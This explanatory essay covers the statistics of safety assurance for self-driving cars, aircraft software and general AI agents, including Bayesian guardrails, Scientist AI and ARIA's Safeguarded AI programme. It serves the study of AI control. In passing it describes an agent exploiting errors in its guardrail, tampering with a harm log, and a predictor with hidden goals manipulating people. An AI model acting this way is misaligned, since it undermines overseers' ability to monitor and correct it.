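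The spacecraft robot completed 20 runs without a collision, so the rule gives an upper limit of 15 per cent on the probability of a collision in a run. Showing that p is at most 10⁻⁸ takes 300 million plans without a failure, or 95 years of driving. If there is one failure, the upper limit rises to 4.7/n, and showing the same bound takes 150 years of driving.

A fleet of 1,000 cars can drive for a total of 95 years in 35 days. But their driving time can be pooled only if all the cars run the same software and their failures are independent, which they may not be if the whole fleet drives through the same storm.

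Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a confidence level of 95 per cent means a car with a failure rate above the acceptable limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the car has a 95 per cent chance of being safe enough. If a company tested 100 designs that were all slightly too dangerous, about five would pass.

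With less testing, a car that rarely has accidents is much more likely to be mistaken for one that never has any. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves that 1/p samples are not enough to tell the two apart reliably, where p is the first car's accident probability. For example, a car that crashes once in a million hours on average has a 37 per cent chance of driving for a million hours without a crash.

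In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles a self-driving car would need to drive for its safety to be compared with that of human drivers. In the US in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All figures in the table are for 95 per cent confidence.

| What the test should show | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries | Miles for crashes |
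|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for humans, if the car has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for humans, if it is in fact 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show before release that self-driving cars cause fewer deaths.

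### Predicting other drivers

The rule of three applies to tests of a finished system. Many planners also need to learn a tube around another car's predicted path that the real path will leave with only a small probability δ. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) examined whether the methods of the time could learn such a tube for a δ of 10⁻⁸. The lowest δ they found in the literature was 0.001.

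They used the highD dataset, which contains drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, and cut it into ten-second trajectories. They made the task easier in three ways:

- The training data contained close matches for every test trajectory, so there was no covariate shift.
- The models knew in advance which lane each driver would end up in.
- An error counted only if it occurred within two seconds, because a real car would then make a new plan.

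Models that assume a normal distribution, which the paper says include Gaussian processes and robust regression, were roughly accurate when δ was 0.01 or higher. At lower values they were very inaccurate, and the learned models often misjudged the probability of rare events by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of up to four normal distributions were no more accurate at these lower values.

Drivers nearly always stay in their lane but very occasionally swerve. Under a normal distribution, a deviation of more than five standard deviations occurs about 6 times in 10 million. If one driver in 10,000 swerves that far, the model underestimates the risk by a factor of about 175. The tube at five standard deviations was also so wide that it reached into the neighbouring lanes, which would make it hard for another car to drive alongside.

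Quantile methods look for the smallest tube that contains a share 1 − δ of the training trajectories, without assuming a particular distribution. But a data set of 10,000 trajectories contains only about one rare enough to show where the tube for δ = 0.0001 should end. In the experiments, the amount of data needed grew in proportion to 1/δ. If this trend continued to δ = 10⁻⁸, trillions of kilometres of driving data would be needed. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the US drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

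The rule of three requires 300 million ten-second windows, which at 100 kilometres an hour cover only 83 million kilometres. That is enough to test the average failure rate, over all situations, of a tube that already exists. Cheng and colleagues needed far more data because their models also had to learn the right tube for each situation.

The projection is uncertain because it extends a straight line several orders of magnitude beyond the data. Cheng and colleagues support it with a theorem that gives a similar lower bound on the data needed, and they infer that other methods can't scale better. But the theorem concerns the worst case over all distributions, so a method based on a correct assumption about how people drive could need less data.

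### Is 10⁻⁸ the right target?

Cheng and colleagues chose 10⁻⁸ because they estimated from US accident data that human drivers achieve a δ below 10⁻⁷. Whether that is strict enough depends on the kind of failure. At 30 miles an hour, the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used correspond to these probabilities:

| Event | Probability per ten seconds |
|---|---|
| Death | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Reported injury | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
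| Reported crash | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

A failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per ten seconds of driving would make a car more than six times as safe as a human driver if each failure injured someone, but 11 times as dangerous if each failure killed someone.

In another respect the target is stricter than necessary, because a driver who leaves the predicted tube does not always cause a crash. The other car may swerve away, or the self-driving car may have time to brake. If only one in a hundred of these prediction errors led to a crash, a δ of 10⁻⁶ for the tube would be enough for a crash probability of 10⁻⁸. But an engineer would need data on these rare errors to estimate that share.

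### The same problem in aircraft software

NASA researchers reached a similar conclusion about aircraft long before self-driving cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a control program whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. If the program processes ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 per flight, so the failure probability per input must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At the maximum allowed failure rate, the average time to a failure would be 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

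Developers fix faults as they find them, but extrapolating from the improvement still gives impractically long times to reach the target. In data that Butler and Finelli analysed, one program's failure probability fell from 98 per cent per input to 0.08 per cent over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. For six programs, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

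Zhao and colleagues likewise reject safety claims based on the trend in disengagements, which are occasions when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. They do consider such trends useful for planning.

Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and can be tested quickly. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with a flight controller, which needs new inputs many times a second.

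### What robotaxi data show in 2026

Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
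|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The difference in serious-injury crashes is far too large to be chance. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, and Waymo had about three. At 95 per cent confidence, three crashes rule out a true rate of more than 7.8 crashes over that distance.

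At an average speed of 25 miles an hour, that limit corresponds to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per ten seconds. So for serious-injury crashes, the fleet's record is already better than the 10⁻⁸ that Cheng and colleagues aimed for. Their result concerned learned predictions of other drivers, whereas the record measures how often the whole car crashes, so the record does not refute it. The record also doesn't provide a valid tube for a planner to use.

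The data do not yet show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, and the company says it has not driven enough miles for that comparison. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give a US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. At that rate, we would expect 3.3 deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the national rate.

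But there has been at least one death. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* says that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and was fatally hit by another car. With one death, the upper limit is 1.75, regardless of who was at fault. The comparison with the national rate is rough because that rate includes motorways and rural roads.

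Waymo produced these figures itself, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers judged which crashes were serious enough for a police report and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

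The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. That average includes drunk and tired drivers, so the figures don't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. The figures also don't cover snow or motorways, and Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 to fix problems around construction sites.

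They also cannot be applied to other companies. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, note that US federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. As of December 2025, only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis.

### What happens after a software update

*Certified Control* (2021), a paper on the design of self-driving cars, states that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles driven before the change. This is strictly correct, because a single faulty line could make a safe car dangerous. Zhao and colleagues add that moving the car to a new environment can change its failure rate.

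Suppose a new version has driven 20 million miles without a death or serious injury. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 12 times the national rate. For serious injuries, the limit is 0.15 per million miles, which is below the human rate of 0.21. The new version's own record can therefore support a claim about serious injuries fairly soon, but not one about deaths.

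Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because each version alone has too little data. It argues that the combined miles measure the overall effect of its technology, and it assesses each new version separately before release. Combining the miles is reasonable if each version resembles the last and the checks before release are good. The combined record is then evidence about the company's development process. But even if 20 versions in a row have been safe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15 per cent on the share of future versions that are unsafe.

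The problem is worse for a controller that keeps learning, because it never builds up a long record with one policy. Testing the final policy does not show whether the learning phase was safe.

### Ways to manage with fewer miles

According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020 and driven about 20 million on real roads. But a simulator produces rare events only as often as its designers specified. If simulated drivers follow a normal distribution fitted to ordinary traffic, they will swerve less often than real drivers do, and simulating more miles won't correct this.

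Simulation is more convincing for questions that don't depend on how often an event occurs. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

Importance sampling simulates rare events more often than they would naturally occur, then weights each result by the density ratio to correct the estimate. Suppose a car crashes only if the driver ahead brakes sharply while the sun dazzles the car's own camera. If these two events are independent and each has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the crash probability is 10⁻⁸, and ordinary simulation needs about 10 billion runs to estimate it to within 10 per cent.

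If the engineer raises both probabilities to 10 per cent, 1 per cent of runs end in a crash. Each crash then gets a weight of (10⁻⁴/0.1)², or one millionth. Ten thousand runs produce about 100 crashes, which gives the same accuracy with a million times fewer runs. However, the estimate is accurate only if the assumed probabilities are. If drivers are ten times more likely to brake sharply when the sun is low, the true risk is 10⁻⁷. The engineer also has to know which events to make more common.

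**Extreme-value models** estimate the probability of a crash from near misses, which are much more frequent. Suppose the gap to other cars falls below 1 metre in one encounter in 10,000 and below half a metre in one in a million. If a gap of zero is a hundred times rarer still, it occurs in one encounter in 100 million.

In the standard formula for such tails, this steady decrease corresponds to a shape parameter ξ of 0. If ξ were 0.1, the crash probability would be about 15 times higher, but a million encounters would contain two gaps below half a metre instead of one, a difference too small to detect.

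Some crashes also happen without any earlier near misses. A car that normally keeps a large distance from the pedestrians it sees may still hit one at full speed if its camera overlooks that person. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* similarly objects that the relation between near misses and accidents probably does not hold for difficult rare cases.

**Independent parts.** If three programs vote on each output, the system fails only when at least two are wrong at once. Suppose each program handles one input a second and is wrong on one input in a million. Butler and Finelli calculate that the system's probability of failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour if the programs' errors are independent. If the errors are not independent, the probability could be as high as 1 per cent per hour.

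Separate teams often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that far more errors coincided than if the versions had failed independently.

Testing can't establish independence at the required level either. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independent failures should coincide about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually coincide once in 10 million hours, there is still a 92 per cent chance that no coincidence will occur in a 100-year test. Cheng and colleagues think independence may be a fair assumption for errors in different sensors, but not for predictions of human behaviour.

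**Prior knowledge about the car.** Zhao and colleagues developed a Bayesian method for engineers who can justify only part of a prior. The engineer states a probability θ that the failure rate is at most some very low value ε. The method then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with this statement. If the car has no failures, that prior places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the rate p that the engineer wants to rule out. The number of miles needed to reach a posterior probability c that the rate is below p is:

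n = ln( c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ) / (p − ε)

If p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, ε is a hundredth of that, and c is 95 per cent, an engineer who starts with θ = 0.9 needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. With θ = 0.5, the engineer needs 273 million, which is barely fewer. With θ = 0.95, the engineer needs none, because the prior already gives the required 95 per cent confidence.

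The method is very sensitive to failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile as an example of the lowest rate current vehicle technology could achieve. With that figure and θ = 0.9, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. The least favourable prior is now one in which a good car would almost never be involved in a fatal crash, so one death is strong evidence that the car is not good.

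Engineers need evidence other than road tests to justify a high θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and does not use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

Cheng and colleagues propose replacing some of the statistics with traffic rules, which are assumptions about what other drivers will not do. One such assumption is that a driver who has signalled that they will give way won't suddenly accelerate into the merging car. A planner can then ignore that possibility, so it needs a much narrower tube.

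People do break such rules, so the overall risk still depends on how often they break them. But if drivers break a rule once in 100,000 encounters, engineers can measure that rate with far less data than they would need for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸. The car also needs a way to respond when it detects another driver breaking the rule.

### What certification requires

Software certification relies mainly on how engineers developed and checked the software, not on a measured failure rate. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets stricter requirements for specifying, reviewing and testing code when a failure would have more serious consequences. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case, so he does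 not expect standards to require it.

Some industries do use operating records as evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues cite "proven in use" arguments in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and EN 50129, a railway standard. Waymo decides whether to release its self-driving software based on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by analysis and tests, that the remaining risk is reasonable. After release, it uses the crash record to check whether that argument was right.

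Rules for conventional software fit machine learning poorly. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper by experts from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF. It explains that data determine what a learned component does, rather than written instructions as in conventional software. Reviewing a neural network's code therefore reveals little about its behaviour. The white paper lists probabilistic assessment among seven main challenges for certification.

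Delseny and colleagues considered only systems that finish learning before they enter service, and called this restriction a reasonable first step. A drone that learned its residual in test flights and then stopped learning could fall within that scope, but one that kept updating its model in service would not.

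## Bayesian bounds on harm from general AI agents

A general AI agent is a program that chooses its own steps in carrying out open-ended tasks, such as managing a company's computers. Its surroundings include people and other software, so engineers can't derive a model h of them from Newton's laws. Some researchers still want to treat such agents like the pendulum and the drone, by bounding the uncertainty and permitting only actions acceptable in the worst plausible case.

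### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general framework. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
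- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

A tube-based predictive controller fits this description. Its world model is the dynamics with an error bound, its specification is the safe set, and its verifier is the tube calculation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough for powerful systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A proof also covers inputs that no one tested, provided the world model is right.

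In response to the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proven safe in it for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Like other per-step guarantees, this bound weakens as n grows. To account for human behaviour, they suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety under all of them, as reachability analysis does for wind.

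They also argue that an AI can endanger humanity only if its plans work reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. But an accurate model inside an AI may be impossible to audit, and they acknowledge that models of human behaviour may have to trade interpretability for accuracy. Finally, they point out that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong.

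### A committee of theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out the mathematics for one kind of verifier. They consider a set of theories of the world that fit the data equally well, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If the verifier uses the highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts, the true probability can't be higher. A majority vote among the theories doesn't guarantee this, because the right one may be in the minority.

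In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the full argument has five steps:

1. There is a finite or countable set of candidate theories, one of which is true. Each theory gives probabilities for future observations and for harm after any proposed action.
2. A prior gives the true theory a probability above zero.
3. The data turn the prior into a posterior probability for each theory.
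4. A guardrail, a program that checks each action in advance, finds the highest probability of harm among the theories that are still plausible.
5. If that probability exceeds a threshold C, the guardrail rejects the action.

The fourth step gives a valid bound only if the data have not made the true theory look implausible. Bengio and colleagues prove different results about this condition for independent and dependent data.

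If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two theories are identical, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under it, and picks the theory with the largest product. Once the true theory has the highest posterior probability, the guardrail can pick another theory only if harm is more probable under that theory. From then on, the probability of harm under the chosen theory is an upper bound on the true probability of harm. But the result doesn't specify how many observations this takes, so nobody can tell when the bound begins to hold.

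An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. For such data, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. The proof uses the same betting argument as the formula for the scaling factor β, but replaces the gambler's wealth with the reciprocal of the posterior probability.

The guardrail then ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all higher-ranked theories. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the true theory stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm for an action under any theory in the set is an upper bound on that action's true probability of harm.

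### Deleting an old folder

Suppose an agent plans to delete an old folder from a company's computers, and there are two theories: the folder is in use, or it is abandoned. If it is in use, programs open it on a random 10 per cent of days, and deleting it has a 50 per cent chance of causing harm. If it is abandoned, nothing ever opens it, and the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent. The prior probability that it is in use is 10 per cent. For δ = 5 per cent, α must be below 0.005, so the engineer sets it to 0.0049.

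The table shows what happens if nothing opens the folder for a while. The "average" is the mean probability of harm across the theories, weighted by each theory's posterior probability.

| Days without access | Posterior probability of "in use" | Average | Bound for independent data | Bound for dependent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 18 | 1.6% | 0.92% | 50% | 50% |
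| 30 | 0.47% | 0.33% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 39 | 0.18% | 0.19% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With a threshold of 1 per cent, a guardrail based on the average would allow the deletion after 18 days. If the folder is in use, there is a 15 per cent chance that nothing opens it for that long. The rule for dependent data requires a wait of 30 days, which reduces the chance of this mistake to 4.2 per cent, just within δ. However, the agent also has to wait 30 days to delete a folder that really is abandoned.

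The threshold C also limits only the risk of each action, not of the whole run.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten options had a random subset of ten possible features. A hidden list determined which features were worth a point, and each reward included random noise. Only 1,024 lists were possible, so a computer could calculate the posterior exactly.

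The bandit exploded and ended the run if a reward exceeded a limit, which was roughly the average reward expected from the best option. The most rewarding options were therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. Each run had up to 25 choices, and each setting had 10,000 runs.

- A guardrail that knew the true theory prevented nearly all explosions when C was small enough, but there were many at C = 0.1.
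- A guardrail that used the average prevented all explosions at small values of C and allowed frequent ones at larger values.
- The rule for dependent data rejected almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected little and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed about as well as the average.
- The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the rule for dependent data with a small α, although its assumption of independence was false here.

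A guarantee with δ = 5 per cent requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. At α = 0.1, the theorem gives no guarantee. The bound still held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer options. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding.

The experiment therefore shows no clear advantage for the cautious rule over simple averaging. However, it drew the hidden lists from the prior, which is the ideal case for averaging. A fairer test would use a prior that gives the true theory too little weight.

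### Is the true theory in the set?

Like the bounds for machines with a misspecified prior, these bounds can fail if the true theory is not in the set. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two wrong theories, one that heads come up 60 per cent of the time and the other that tails do. A surplus of 12 heads makes the first theory 130 times as probable as the second, but a later surplus of tails reverses this, so the posterior never settles.

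Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that a broad enough set can avoid this problem. Their set contains causal models written in natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which they argue can express every known scientific model.

But the true theory also needs a reasonable prior probability, because α depends on it. The 2026 paper proposes a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory's description. A theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down is only about 125 characters of text. If the true theory is that long and each bit halves the prior probability, its prior probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be even smaller.

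A false theory of the same length then stays in the set until there are about 1,004 bits of evidence against it. In the folder example, each day without access provides 0.15 bits of evidence that the folder is abandoned, so ruling out the alternative would take 18 years. Evidence can accumulate much faster when theories disagree sharply, but many dangerous theories may make nearly the same predictions as the true one until the harm occurs.

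Bengio and colleagues (2024) suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong. They list this as an open problem.

### Can a neural network compute the posterior?

The exact posterior is usually intractable outside small examples like the bandit. Dalrymple and colleagues expect neural networks and sampling methods to approximate it, with errors that shrink as computing power grows. That is a reason for optimism about the method, but a guarantee also requires a bound on the error that remains when the agent acts. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of such errors as another open problem.

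The cautious rule is harder to approximate than an average because it depends on improbable theories. By the rule of three, an algorithm needs about 60,000 random samples from the posterior to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a theory with a probability of 0.00005. It could instead search specifically for plausible theories that predict harm, but failing to find any would not prove that none exist.

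An agent can also exploit errors in the approximation, just as a planner tends to choose actions whose danger its model underestimates. The exact bound avoids this problem because it holds for all actions simultaneously.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

The pendulum's safety limit is an angle, but harm from a chatbot's advice depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking harm once an agent optimises against the substitute, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Learning a specification from human choices doesn't necessarily solve this, because different preferences can explain the same choices even with unlimited data.

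They reply that many useful systems need only a narrow specification. For example, a DNA synthesiser should be unable to make certain pathogens. For broader specifications, AI could help by finding cases where two draft specifications give different answers. They also note that most other approaches to AI safety need a specification too.

The committee argument treats harm as a yes-or-no event but does not define it. Bengio and colleagues suggest including different interpretations of harm among the theories. Suppose a company learns about harm from a complaints log. "Harm occurred" and "the log recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the log works. If an agent tampers with the log, the new data will favour the wrong interpretation.

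With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both interpretations until the log first fails. If tampering counts as harm under the correct interpretation, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. This is an advantage over a system that uses only the best-fitting interpretation. However, a small α also made the guardrail reject almost everything in the bandit experiment.

### What carries over from physical machines

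| Physical machine | General agent in the committee argument |
|---|---|
| State | The history and circumstances in which the agent proposes an action; nobody has to be able to measure the full state |
| Known model and residual | No such division; the candidate theories cover everything |
| Kernel | Prior over theories |
| Limit B on the RKHS norm | Lower limit on the prior probability of the true theory |
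| Uniform error bound | The true theory stays in the plausible set at all times |
| Safe set | Outcomes that do not count as harm |
| Lipschitz constant | None |
| Initial safe policy | None; the guardrail can only reject actions |
| Forward invariance or a safe way back | None |

The norm corresponds closely to the prior probability. Both measure how complex the truth is relative to the engineer's choice of kernel or prior, and data can't confirm either. A cautious value for either can also leave the controller or agent with no permitted actions.

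With no known model to start from, the regression must learn the whole function instead of only a residual, which is a much larger problem. There is also no Lipschitz constant, because situations described in words have no measure of distance comparable to the distance between physical states. Changing "delete the copy" to "delete the original" replaces only one word but may change the outcome completely.

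The lack of an initial safe policy matters because refusing to act is not always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's database may leave it unusable. Conformal Policy Control starts from a policy with acceptable risk, whereas the bandit ended the run when the guardrail rejected every option. The definition of harm could include losing every safe way to continue, as with the car and the fallen tree, but the theories would then have to predict the agent's own later actions.

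### Scientist AI

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, which TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes as a system that makes predictions but can't act independently. One of its intended uses is as a guardrail for other agents. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warned that even a predictor that can't act could manipulate people through its answers if it had goals of its own.

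In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor. The training data distinguish between "someone claimed X" and "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The training process also never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. The guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted risk of releasing it exceeds that of withholding it by too much. Withholding an answer can trigger a fallback policy, which engineers have to supply.

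The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C_bad is the most that training can multiply this share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most 100 times as common, the probability is at most 1 in 10,000. (These numbers are illustrative.)

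Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C_bad is small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. One objection is that a network might develop hidden goals by accident, or have knowledge that does not appear in its answers. They reply that hidden goals would either show up in the predictor's explanations or cause errors that training penalises, but they concede that the problem of hidden knowledge is not fully solved. The argument is plausible, but the theorem does not prove that either factor is small.

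The 2024 and 2026 results also protect against different failures. The 2024 bound limits the probability of harm under the true theory, but assumes an exact posterior. The 2026 theorem allows for an imperfect neural network, but measures harm by the exact posterior, which may be wrong about the world. It also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. So neither result bounds the real probability of harm from an agent with a learned guardrail.

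Building the system will be expensive. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio considers it essential that the guardrail be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero for a larger research team and computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. There is still no finished algorithm for converting ordinary text into the required training data, only a list of requirements.

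### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme with a similar aim. It wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries behind a "gatekeeper" that checks mathematical guarantees, but it has since changed the programme's direction.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models. Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon acquire many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for the cancelled work went to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The current director, Ammann, adds in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making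 society more resilient.

ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The £59 million programme now has eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million and address problems such as containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. These reasons don't imply a flaw in the mathematics of gatekeepers, but the change removes a planned test of the idea on physical systems.

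Software is an easier place to start because a program's code largely determines what it does, so there is much less to learn from data. An AI can write both the program and a proof that it meets its specification, and a small, trusted program can check the proof. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

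The proof still depends on the specification and on assumptions about the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.
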